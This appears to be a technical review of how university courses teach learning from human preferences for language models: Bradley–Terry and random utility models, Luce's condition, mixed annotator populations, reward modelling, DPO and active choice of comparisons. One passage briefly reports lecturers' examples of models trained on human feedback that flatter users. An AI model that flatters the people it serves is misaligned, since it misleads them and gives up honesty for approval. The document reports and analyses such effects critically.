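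| CS224N (2026) | Named in a caption beside the loss | Not covered | Annotators' pay and biases |
| CS685 (2025) | Derived from log-odds | Direct pairs, rankings or converted ratings | Not covered |

The textbook pages in O'Connor's lecture explain the formula best. The derivation starts from the assumption that the log odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores. Solving for the probability then gives the logistic function. This shows where the formula comes from, but not why people's choices should follow it.

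Brunskill describes the model as transitive, meaning that the probability of preferring A to C follows from the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C. If a person prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. An experiment could contradict this prediction, but none of the four lecturers' slides gives an example of people making choices the formula can't describe.

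Brunskill comes closest to covering cases where the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, by defining three kinds of winner whose differences matter mainly in those cases. A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative more than half the time. A Copeland winner has the most wins minus losses in these head-to-head contests. A Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is the average share of comparisons an alternative wins. Under Bradley–Terry, the alternative with the highest utility is all three, so students have no reason to choose between the definitions.

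Now suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. No set of utilities fits these figures. A wins both its contests, so it is the Condorcet and Copeland winner. But B wins 69.5% of its comparisons on average, against A's 51%, so B is the Borda winner. Brunskill's slide obscures this difference by defining a Borda win against another alternative as winning more than half the time, which gives A two points and B one. Under that definition, the Borda and Copeland winners are always the same.

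The lecturers teach less about which questions to ask. O'Connor tells students that they can collect ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5 and convert them into pairs. This is convenient but loses information, because ratings of 5 and 1 produce the same pair as ratings of 5 and 4, and two equal ratings produce no pair. In CS224R, students learn a procedure that alternates between asking for comparisons and training the policy. Liu notes that this focuses the questions on the current policy's behavior, but that an inconsistent judge can misdirect training.

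CS224R and CS234 both cite driving research by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in which a program chose the comparisons. None of the slides gives a rule for choosing the next pair to compare. CS234 students may be able to work one out later, because Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* lists four sessions on bandits and exploration, the study of what to try when the answer is uncertain.

Yang gives the most direct account of the annotators, who are often low-paid workers overseas and whose biases can end up in the model. One slide shows how a reward model scores the answer "I am from" followed by different country names, as an example of an unintended effect of preference training. CS336, Stanford's course on building a language model from scratch, seems to have gone further in spring 2026. According to Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch* (2026), an automatic summary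 of a lecture recording, the lecturer linked annotators' backgrounds to the political leanings of trained models and said that non-experts gave too much weight to formatting, while experts paid more attention to facts. An automatic summary is weaker evidence than the lecturer's slides, but the other courses mostly lack such specific points.

Sharma warns students that human preferences are unreliable, citing models that flatter users or overuse emojis. Sharma's remedies are feedback from AI models and rewards that a program can check. Such rewards also compete with human feedback for lecture time, and in CS224R they lead into the guest lecture on reasoning. Yang and Sharma mostly treat people's judgments as noisy or biased. Better annotation could partly fix those problems, but it would not help when two careful annotators want different answers. None of the four lectures covers how to combine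 such conflicting preferences or what DPO does with them by default.

### Is one lecture enough?

The lecturers disagree on which training method is better. Yang tells students that DPO outperforms earlier methods and that almost all open-source language models now use it. Slides from another UMass Amherst lecture on alignment say that well-tuned PPO is usually better, citing two comparisons. Sharma's summary is consistent with both views. It describes RLHF as very effective when tuned well but expensive and hard to get right, and DPO as simple but unable to learn from new responses generated during training. DPO is probably the better starting point for a student with one graphics card and a week, but not necessarily the better method for a company with a large team.

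DPO is also much easier to teach. Its derivation uses only logarithms and averages, and students can program the resulting loss in a few lines. In the textbook draft that O'Connor used, the PPO section was marked "coming soon", while the DPO section was complete.

The best argument for covering human feedback briefly is that students on these courses have to build things. CS234 includes the basics of RLHF in its assignments. In CS224R, students who don't propose their own project implement a basic reinforcement learning set-up for a language model and improve it. An hour on axioms of choice wouldn't prepare them for either. A lecturer with 75 minutes can't teach both a working method and the theory behind it, and for most of these students the method is the right priority.

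Still, the most useful additions would take very little time. One slide with the three percentages above would show that Bradley–Terry can fail. On another, the lecturer could ask what the model should do if half the annotators want short answers and half want long ones. Yang spends 25 minutes on DPO in CS224N and could probably spare five minutes for these slides. In *Learning from Human Preferences*, for CS329X, a Stanford course on human-centred language models, Yang allots only 15 minutes to DPO and its variants. Brunskill instead uses one slide to tell students that the subject draws on social choice and economics as well as AI, and to refer them to CS329H.

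The CS329X slides, probably from autumn 2025, start with the many forms feedback can take, including edits, written comments and eye tracking. In the first homework assignment, students annotate their own preferences and then personalise a language model to them. Yang tells them to "take annotation seriously". Choosing between two nearly equal answers will teach students something about noisy preference data that they can't learn from a formula. But each model learns from one student, so students don't have to combine the preferences of classmates who disagree.

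## Choice models: the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula

General courses start from the Bradley–Terry formula or from an assumption very close to it. The textbook pages in O'Connor's lecture assume that the log odds of a choice equal the difference between two scores. Lambert gives each item a hidden strength and writes down the probability that one item beats another. CS329H starts one step earlier, with a theory of how people choose. It covered random utility models and their axioms in the second week of term (Stanford University, 2026). The formula follows from these models in a few lines of mathematics, and students can see which assumption is wrong when it fails.

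### Utility plus noise

In a random utility model, a person's liking for an alternative at a given moment is its utility plus random noise, and the person picks the alternative with the highest total. The noise stands for everything the analyst can't see, such as a passing mood or a sentence the person skipped. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the noise is independent across alternatives and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−e^−x).

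Koyejo's slides state this result without proof. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof that amounts to turning the choice into a race.

1. Give each alternative a strength v equal to e raised to the power of its utility, so that u(A) = log v(A).
2. Let Y be the waiting time for an event that happens at random, once per minute on average. Then −log Y has a Gumbel distribution, so it can serve as the noise.
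3. The total for A is log v(A) − log Y, or log(v(A)/Y). The highest total therefore belongs to the alternative with the smallest Y/v.
4. Y/v(A) is the waiting time for an event that happens v(A) times per minute on average. Each alternative now has an alarm clock that rings at its own average rate, and the person picks the one whose clock rings first.
5. A's clock rings at time y with density v(A)e^(−v(A)y), and a rival clock is still silent at that time with probability e^(−v(B)y). Multiplying these together and integrating over all y gives v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)). With more rivals, the denominator is the sum of all the strengths.

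For two alternatives, dividing the numerator and denominator by v(A) gives the logistic function of the utility gap. If the goldfish couplets have a utility 1 higher, the clocks' rates are 2.718 and 1, and the couplets win 73% of the time, as before. For larger sets, economists call the formula the multinomial logit.

Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's model instead. If each alternative's noise has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent draws has standard deviation √2·s, so

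P(A preferred to B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·s)),

where Φ is the cumulative form of the bell curve. Pairs of alternatives can hardly tell the two models apart. If people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, Thurstone's model predicts that they will prefer A to C 89% of the time, against Bradley–Terry's 88%. Even if the first two percentages were known exactly, it would take about 4,000 judgments of A against C to detect the difference.

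Yellott also showed that other noise distributions besides the Gumbel, none of them very natural, produce exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs. The noise must be Gumbel only when people also choose from sets of three, so a company that collects only pairs can't learn the shape of the noise from its data. Stanford's *Glossary* calls Luce's independence condition equivalent to independent Gumbel noise, which is correct for choices from larger sets but not for pairs alone.

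The source of the noise also matters, because developers of language models usually pool judgments from many annotators. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat each annotator as consistent but with a personal bias for or against each answer, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The formula then holds if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution and is drawn independently for each pair. Independent draws are implausible for real annotators, because someone who dislikes long answers probably dislikes most of them, which makes their biases for two long answers correlated.

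### Rankings and ratings

The same theory covers data other than pairs. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. If answers A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, a person puts A first with probability 3/6 and then B ahead of C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 1/3.

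OpenAI instead split the InstructGPT contractors' rankings into pairs. Multiplying the three pair probabilities (0.6, 0.75 and 0.67) gives 0.3, which is too low. Treating the pairs as independent assigns a fifth of the total probability to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

For ratings from 1 to 5, Koyejo teaches the ordered logit. It adds noise to the person's utility, and four cut-offs divide the possible values into five intervals, one for each rating. Unlike O'Connor's conversion to pairs, this preserves how far apart two ratings are. The basic version assumes everyone uses the same cut-offs, so a harsh rater looks like someone who got worse answers.

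### What Luce's independence condition buys

Luce's independence condition restates the 1959 axiom in terms of odds: the odds between two alternatives do not change when others are added or removed. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides for economists, states it formally. For any set S containing A and B,

P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}).

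Many authors call this IIA, for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition on group rankings has the same abbreviation but is a different requirement.

Luce's condition makes choices far easier to describe. Ten answers form 1,013 different sets of two or more, and it takes 4,097 numbers to record how often people would pick each answer from each set. Under the condition, nine numbers are enough, because each answer has a single utility and one of the ten can be fixed at zero. For n alternatives, the count falls from (n − 2)·2^(n−1) + 1 to n − 1. Stanford's *Conclusion* describes this as reducing an exponentially large problem to a linear one. Econometrics slides from the University of Chicago (2023) add that an analyst who models utility as a function of measurable characteristics can predict demand for a product nobody has yet been offered. A reward model makes the same kind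 of prediction when it scores a new answer.

Luce's condition implies a product rule for pairs. When people choose among A, B and C, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, because P(B) cancels. Under Luce's condition, each of these odds is the same when people see only two of the three. So if people prefer A to B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B to C 75% of the time (odds of 3), they must prefer A to C 82% of the time (odds of 4.5).

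This is the condition's only observable consequence in pair data. Ten answers form 45 pairs but have only nine free utilities, so the model predicts 36 of the 45 percentages from the other nine, and the data could contradict those predictions.

### A near-copy of an answer

In the best-known counterexample to Luce's condition, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the condition implies that a third of commuters will choose each option, although no driver has a reason to switch to a bus.

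Suppose half of a chatbot's users want a concise answer, A, and half want a detailed one, B. The developer adds B′, which is B with a few words changed. Users split evenly between A and B and between A and B′, and they choose between B and B′ at random, so all three utilities are equal.

| Answer | Formula's prediction | Users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| A (concise) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B (detailed) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
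| B′ (near-copy of B) | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Users who want a concise answer still pick A, while the others divide between B and B′, so the odds of A over B rise from 1 to 2. The formula's error grows with the number of copies. If a developer shows ten answers and nine are in the same detailed style, the formula predicts that one user in ten will pick the concise answer, but half actually would.

The University of Chicago slides attribute the bus problem to the assumption of independent noise. In the race, B′ gets its own alarm clock, so the detailed style has two chances to ring first. But whatever makes a user like B also makes that user like B′. Yellott describes a case where copies don't cause this problem. Someone is choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and the host puts out several identical cups of each. The chance of picking coffee should not change, and under Luce's condition it doesn't.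 Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The problem arises when some alternatives have more copies than others, as happens when a language model writes most of its answers in one style.

Pair data can't reveal the problem in this example, because all the odds are 1 and the product rule holds. A reward model could predict every pair as well as possible and still mispredict what users would pick from three answers.

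Adding a slightly better copy of an option can produce comparisons that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models* gives Gérard Debreu's example of a traveller torn between Rome and Paris. The traveller always prefers Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone, but the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between Paris and Rome. In the chatbot case, let B+ be B with a typing error corrected, and suppose 90% of users prefer it to B. The product rule predicts that 90% will also prefer B+ to A, but only 50% do, because half still want the concise answer, A.

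### Why a mixed population breaks the condition

*Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes, lists three reasons why real choices violate the usual axioms: noise, irrationality, and groups whose members want different things. The third reason alone can make a group's choices violate Luce's condition, even if each member's choices satisfy it.

Suppose half the users choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half choose B over A 90% of the time. Both groups treat B′ exactly like B. In the first group, the strengths of A, B and B′ are 9, 1 and 1. In the second they are 1, 9 and 9.

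| | A against B | A from all three | B from all three | Odds of A over B, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer concise | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9 |
| Prefer detailed | 10% | 5% | 47% | 1/9 |
| Everyone | 50% | 44% | 28% | 1.5 |

Neither group's odds change when B′ is added, but the population's odds go from 1 to about 1.5. B′ takes most of its users from the second group, who would mostly have picked B, so B loses more users than A does. Averaging across groups preserves probabilities but not their ratios, and Luce's condition is about ratios.

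A good fit for each individual therefore doesn't justify trusting a pooled model. The violation also isn't evidence of a fault in the users, whose choices are all perfectly consistent with the theory.

### Taught remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to record whatever the users disagree about. In a CS329H lecture, Truong, Koyejo's co-author on the Stanford text, offers this as a partial reply to critics who say that choices depend on context, since an analyst can in principle always add more context to the model. The two groups would no longer be mixed if each prompt included whether the user wanted a short answer, but most prompts lack this information.

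Economists often change the assumptions about the noise instead. Ransom's University of Oklahoma lecture *GEV* covers nested logit, which puts the two buses in one group and lets their noise be correlated. This works well for buses, but someone has to define the groups, and chatbot answers have no obvious ones. Koyejo's slides suggest Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations. The choice probabilities then have no simple formula, and a model of ten alternatives has up to 55 variances and covariances.

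Factor models calculate a person's utility for an item by multiplying each of the person's hidden numbers by the item's matching number and adding the products. If one factor is brevity and another is detail, B and B′ get nearly the same numbers, so someone who likes one will like the other. Factor models need more data, because two factors for 1,000 users and ten answers require 2,020 numbers instead of nine. The developer also has to know which user made each choice, and a new user has no numbers until they have answered some questions.

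In a factor model, someone who likes length will always prefer a longer answer. The ideal-point model avoids this by placing people and items in the same space and making utility fall with the distance between them. A user whose ideal is 400 words will then reject both 50 words and 4,000. Truong notes that the geometry can make preferences faster to learn, but that the developer has to choose a measure of distance and assume the space is right. (The slide sets utility equal to the distance, which would make people choose the farthest item. It should be minus the distance.)

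Mixture models assume that the population consists of several types of people, each with its own utilities. Ransom's *Preference Heterogeneity with Mixture Distributions* teaches a version with a fixed number of types and one in which tastes vary continuously. The EM algorithm, a common way to fit the first version, estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, refits the types' utilities, and repeats. The analyst has to choose the number of types, and the algorithm can converge to a poor solution.

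Fitting a mixture also requires more than one choice from each person. If every user compares A and B once and half choose A, the data can't distinguish two opposed groups from users who all choose at random. Asking everyone a second, similar question would help. Users choosing at random would pick the same style both times in half of cases, while users from the two groups in the table would do so 82% of the time.

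Gaussian processes remedy a different problem by replacing a simple formula for utility with a flexible curve over the features of an answer. They also show how uncertain each part of the curve is. In Stanford's slides for the *Learning* chapter, the curve still goes into the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so if everyone shares one curve, Luce's condition still holds and the model still gets the near-copy example wrong. The amount of computation also grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so ten times as many answers take about 1,000 times as much work. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers models for people who can't tell similar options apart or who have several conflicting utilities.

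For pooled data from a mixed population, mixtures and factor models look like the most useful of these, because they model the disagreement itself. Yet the Stanford text, which calls Luce's condition a central theme of *Foundations*, tells instructors they can skip the sections there on going beyond Bradley–Terry. The 2026 course gives factor models their own session. *Conclusion* lists mixtures that find hidden groups as future work, though Ransom's economics course covers mixture models in its sixth lecture.

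### Fitting utilities to choices

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the Bradley–Terry model, finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Stanford's slides explain the calculation using the difference, in each comparison, between an item's result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its predicted probability of winning. If an item's differences add up to more than zero, it has won more often than predicted and its utility should rise. At the best fit, the differences add up to zero for every item.

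Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, apply the same correction after each game instead of waiting for all the results. This makes them a form of stochastic gradient descent, which improves a fit in small steps, each based on one or a few observations. Suppose the looser goldfish poem has a 27% chance of beating the couplets and does. With a step size of 0.1, its utility rises by 0.073 and that of the couplets falls by the same amount. If the couplets win, as expected, their utility rises by only 0.027 and the poem's falls by the same amount. With a fixed step size, the ratings keep fluctuating, but if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, they converge to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

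Maximum likelihood can fail in two ways. First, if people compare poems with poems and essays with essays but never poems with essays, the data can't show how far apart the two groups are. Stanford's slides say that the likelihood is concave, and so suited to optimisation, when comparisons connect all the items. It is concave even without those connections, but they are needed to make the answer unique. Second, if an item wins every comparison, its best-fitting utility is infinite, so engineers usually add a penalty on large utilities.

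Infinite gaps are a real risk for language models because people often judge each pair only once, and a single judgment always looks unanimous. Sun and colleagues cite work by Azar and others showing that DPO can overfit when preferences look certain.

The formula's two main uses also differ in the number of comparisons per item. According to Sun and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, had ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its utility separately, so the reward model has to infer utilities from the text. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the statistical theory, emphasising cases where the numbers of items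 and comparisons both grow without limit.

### Does the assumption matter in practice?

Sun and colleagues justify the model theoretically by proving that if a single true reward exists and is smooth enough, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula will recover differences in that reward, given enough comparisons. They also argue that developers may not need the formula, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to choose the best one.

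Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes a single answer, without its opponent, and predicts whether it won its comparison. They tested it in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the human annotators, with random errors in 5% to 38% of labels. Each new reward model then picked the answer it rated highest out of 500, and the existing model scored that answer.

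The classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and its advantage grew as more of the labels were wrong. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but human annotators probably make more errors than that, since the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate implied an error rate of about 16%.

These results are less damaging to Luce's condition than they may seem. The simulated annotators shared one set of utilities, and their errors followed the logistic function. Bradley–Terry was therefore the correct model of the data and still often lost, so a wrong choice model can't explain its losses. The experiment included no mixed tastes or cycles, so it can't show how either method handles them. The argument about order applies more to picking the best of 500 answers than to RLHF. Widening the gap between the top two scores doesn't change which answer comes first,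 but it makes a policy trained with a KL penalty favour that answer more strongly.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, fitting it yields the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the fitted probabilities depend on which pairs the developer collected.

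The corrected copy B+ shows how much this can matter. Users prefer B+ to B 90% of the time and are evenly split between A and either version. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts that 64% of users prefer B+ to A. If 80% of the comparisons are between B+ and B, the prediction rises to 72%. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and the true figure is 50%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that if the Bradley–Terry model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of responses used to fit it. Its remedy is to directly learn the probability that one response beats another, without giving each response a score.

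Pukdee and colleagues also identify data for which the formula holds exactly. Suppose the winning answers to a prompt come from one distribution and the losing answers, independently, from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. If it makes up 30% of winners and 10% of losers, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Developers can create such data by taking every preferred answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. But the score then measures how likely the strong model is to have written the answer, which may have little to do with what users want.

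*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score for each answer with a probabilistic one and shows that the Bradley–Terry formula is a special case under particular assumptions about the distributions. A more flexible score would not by itself separate users with different tastes.

A developer could check the assumption directly by having users compare three answers in pairs and testing whether the results follow the product rule. The usual data doesn't allow this if each answer appears in only one comparison. For A, B and B+, 300 judgments on each pair would be enough to distinguish the predicted 90% from the actual 50%. Exact copies would pass that test, so the developer would also have to show some users all three answers at once.

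## Elicitation: choosing which comparisons to ask for, and acting before the answers are certain

When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitted utilities depend on which pairs the developer collects, as the corrected copy B+ showed. The choice matters even when the model is right, because some answers narrow down the utilities far more than others. If a thousand people compared the goldfish couplets with a blank page, the developer would learn almost nothing. Statisticians call choosing useful measurements experimental design, and CS329H applies their methods to preferences.

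### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-probability of an answer. If g is the utility gap between A and B, then

I(g) = E[−d²/dg² log P(answer)].

High curvature means the answer quickly becomes less probable as g moves away from its best-fitting value, so few values of g remain plausible.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p of picking A is the logistic function of g. If the person picks A, the log-probability is log p, whose first derivative with respect to g is 1 − p and whose second is −p(1 − p). If the person picks B, the log-probability is log(1 − p), and its second derivative is also −p(1 − p). One comparison therefore contributes p(1 − p) of information about g, whichever answer the person gives. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

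Information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than one divided by the total. To estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.2, a developer needs total information of 25. That takes 100 comparisons if the pair is evenly matched, but 278 if people pick the same option 90% of the time.

Stanford's slides for *Elicitation* use exams to introduce the problem of choosing which questions to ask. In the Rasch model, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. An adaptive test estimates the student's ability, asks a question the student has about an even chance of getting right, updates the estimate and repeats. Very easy and very hard questions reveal little because the result is nearly certain in advance.

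A model may predict a probability of 0.5 because it has no relevant data, or because it has plenty of data showing that people are evenly split. In *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a CS329H lecture on active learning, Truong separates uncertainty that more data can reduce, as in the first case, from randomness that it can't.

Information gain distinguishes the two by subtracting the randomness that would remain if the developer already knew the utilities. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a user picking the couplets 90% of the time and 10% of the time. Its overall prediction is 0.5, which carries one bit of uncertainty. If the developer knew which kind of user this was, 0.47 bits would remain, so an answer provides on average 0.53 bits about which kind it is. If the developer already knows that the user is indifferent, the gain is zero. The best questions are ones the person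 can answer clearly but whose answers the model can't predict. Truong also teaches an approximation that takes less computation, which is to train several models and ask about the cases on which they disagree most.

### Learning several weights at once

Most applications have more than one unknown. Suppose a user's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its detail and its warmth, and a developer wants to learn both weights. For each pair of answers, let x list the differences in the two features. The information from a comparison is now a matrix, p(1 − p)·xxᵀ. The inverse of the sum of these matrices over all comparisons approximates the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain the two estimates are and how their errors are related.

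Statisticians have several ways to reduce a matrix to one number that a program can optimise:

- A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the estimates (the trace of the inverse information matrix).
- D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the weights probably lie.
- E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which improves the least certain combination of weights.

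For D-optimal design, the gain from one more comparison has a simple formula:

gain = log(1 + w·xᵀΣx), where w = p(1 − p).

Suppose the developer starts with a variance of 1 for each weight and no correlation, so Σ is the identity matrix. Every pair is evenly matched, so w is 0.25, and each question varies one feature by one unit.

| Question | D-optimal gain | Fall in total variance |
|---|---|---|
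| Detail, first time | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| Detail, second time | 0.182 | 0.133 |
| Detail, third time | 0.154 | 0.095 |
| Warmth, after any number of questions on detail | 0.223 | 0.200 |

The first question on detail gains log 1.25, or 0.223, and cuts the variance of that weight from 1 to 0.8. Repeating it gains only log 1.2, or 0.182, while a question on warmth still gains 0.223. D-optimal selection therefore selects the warmth question next, without a separate rule about variety. Under the E-optimal criterion, a second question on detail has no value, because warmth is still the less certain weight.

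Stanford's slides sum up the whole topic as measuring where uncertainty is highest, which they illustrate with probabilities near 0.5. This can mislead students when the developer also chooses how different the two answers are. A pair of identical answers has p = 0.5, but x is zero and so is the gain. Suppose the user's true weight on detail is 1. The information about that weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in detail:

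- With a difference of 1, the user picks the more detailed answer 73% of the time, and the information is 0.20.
- With a difference of 2.4, the figures are 92% and 0.44, the highest possible.
- With a difference of 4, they are 98% and 0.28.

The best question is one whose answer is fairly predictable, because a large difference in detail reveals more about the weight than an evenly matched pair does. But the developer needs a rough idea of the weight to find that question.

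The same approach works for questions with more than two options. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues calculate how often to show people each of many lists of items. Their method works whether people rate the items or rank them.

### Finding how a person trades off errors

Metric elicitation, which Gaurush Hiranandani, Koyejo and others published in 2019, applies the idea to a problem with a single unknown. For example, a hospital wants a program that flags patients who may have a disease. Missing a sick patient and alarming a healthy one are both bad, but a doctor may be unable to say how much worse one is than the other. The doctor can still compare two programs' results and say which set of errors is preferable.

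Stanford's slides score each program as

m₁·(sick patients correctly flagged) + m₂·(healthy patients correctly cleared),

with both groups measured as shares of all patients. The best program flags anyone whose probability of disease is at least m₂/(m₁ + m₂). For a doctor who values catching a case four times as much as clearing a healthy patient, that threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Learning the doctor's priorities is therefore the same as learning one threshold.

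Each answer halves the range that could contain the ideal threshold. The doctor first compares two programs with thresholds just below and just above 0.5 and prefers the lower one, so the ideal must be below 0.5. The doctor prefers the lower threshold again around 0.25, then the higher one around 0.125. Seven answers narrow the range to less than 0.01, and ten to less than 0.001. In general, the number of questions grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. Stanford compares this with 1/ε² for general estimation of two weights, where ten times the precision takes 100 times as many questions.

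This efficiency depends on reliable answers. The last few comparisons are between programs that make almost the same errors, and a Bradley–Terry chooser would answer them almost at random. The number of repeated answers needed to settle a comparison grows roughly as one over the squared utility gap, so most of the efficiency could disappear. According to the slides, the method works with noisy answers, which is a fair claim if the doctor's error rate stays well below half as the options become more alike. The method also extends to more complicated scores. F-scores, a common way to combine the two kinds of error, take two searches, and a problem with K classes takes a number of questions proportional to K² log(1/ε).

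### Teaching a car to drive by comparison

The driving research that CS224R and CS234 cite is a harder case, because a driver cares about several things at once. In the 2017 method by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, a car's reward is a weighted sum of known trajectory features, with unknown weights. A person watches two trajectories and picks one. If the person never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every set of weights that favours the other trajectory.

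The program keeps a large sample of candidate weights that fit the answers so far. It searches for the pair of trajectories that would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case. If 1,000 candidates remain and a question splits them 500 to 500, either answer removes half. A question that splits them 900 to 100 might remove only 100. Because people make mistakes, the program reduces the probability of candidates that disagree with an answer instead of deleting them.

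That adjustment causes a problem when the two trajectories are identical. Every candidate then predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the program halves the probability of all of them. The program's measure rates this as highly as a perfect split, even though the candidates' relative probabilities haven't changed and the answer provides no information. Information gain avoids the problem because it gives identical options a score of zero.

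In 2018, Erdem Bıyık and Sadigh extended the approach to batches of questions. Batches save computing time, but the program can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. According to Stanford's slides, a simulated car drove erratically with no answers, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. That is a small number of answers for learning a useful skill, but the slides don't show how the car would have driven after 70 random questions.

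### Active DPO

A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for an exact information matrix. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, simplify the problem by treating everything except the model's last layer as fixed. They assume a log-linear policy, which means that the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features:

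π(y|x) ∝ exp(φ(x, y)·θ).

Here φ(x, y) is the feature vector that enters the last layer, and θ contains the weights to learn. Under this assumption, fitting the DPO loss becomes a form of logistic regression. The information from a pair is again p(1 − p) times a matrix built from the difference in features, with an extra factor of β². The program can then choose pairs with the D-optimal rule from the two-weight example.

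Kveton and colleagues propose two versions. ADPO chooses pairs before anyone has judged them and updates its estimates as answers arrive. ADPO+ also uses answers the developer already has. In their offline setting, people have already judged every pair and the program picks a subset to train on, which saves computing time but doesn't reduce annotation.

Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in the predicted log-odds falls in proportion to d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Stanford's slides incorrectly present this as a limit on the error in the weights. They also describe the rate as the best possible, but Kveton and colleagues say that a different proof would replace d with roughly √d. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 3,000 features, which is typical of a small language model, d/√n doesn't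 fall below 1 until n exceeds nine million.

Their first experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of labelled photographs. They chose one category as the preferred one, paired its photographs with others, and simulated a person's choices with logistic regression. They compared ADPO and ADPO+ with three other methods by the error in predicted log-odds and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. They then tested the methods on Nectar, a preference dataset, using the language models Llama-3.2 and Phi-3, and report that both ADPO and ADPO+ performed well. The photograph experiments can confirm the theory but not its assumptions, because the simulated choices followed the model that the method assumes.

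*ActiveDPO* (2025) measures uncertainty using the gradients of the language model being trained, so the choice of pairs depends on that model. It reports efficient learning across several models and datasets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a method called ADPO, which differs from the method of the same name on Stanford's slides. It requests a human label only when the model is unsure which response people would prefer, and otherwise uses the model's own prediction as the label. This reduces the number of questions, but if the model is confidently wrong, training will reinforce the mistake.

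### Can better questions save 80% of the cost?

Stanford's slides open with the claim that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation cost, but cite no source. To save that much, each chosen comparison would have to be as informative as five random ones.

The InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% agreement rate gives a rough idea of how many fewer comparisons a developer would need by choosing closer pairs. If p is the probability that a person prefers the first response in a pair, two people agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) averaged about 0.137, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. If people were evenly split on every pair, the average would rise to 0.25, and the developer would need about 45% fewer comparisons. Choosing closer pairs could cut comparisons by 80% on its own only if p(1 − p) averaged 0.05 for random pairs, which would mean that people agreed on them 90%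 of the time. Close pairs probably also take longer to judge, so the cost would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of comparisons.

Larger savings are possible when a few pairs are much harder to settle than the rest. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D-optimal design, and the related G-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance of any prediction. Both consider only how uncertain each estimated gap is. If a gap is probably between 1 and 3, the uncertainty is large but the developer already knows which answer people prefer. A gap that is probably between −0.2 and 0.3 is less uncertain, but the winner is still unknown. Zhao and Jun's simpler method asks about the pair with the largest value of

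(half the width of the confidence interval) − |estimated gap|.

They give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap of ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A G-optimal method selects every pair almost equally often, as random selection would, and needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε². Their method settles the easy pairs with few questions and uses the rest on the hard one, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With ten pairs and ε at 0.1, that is 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

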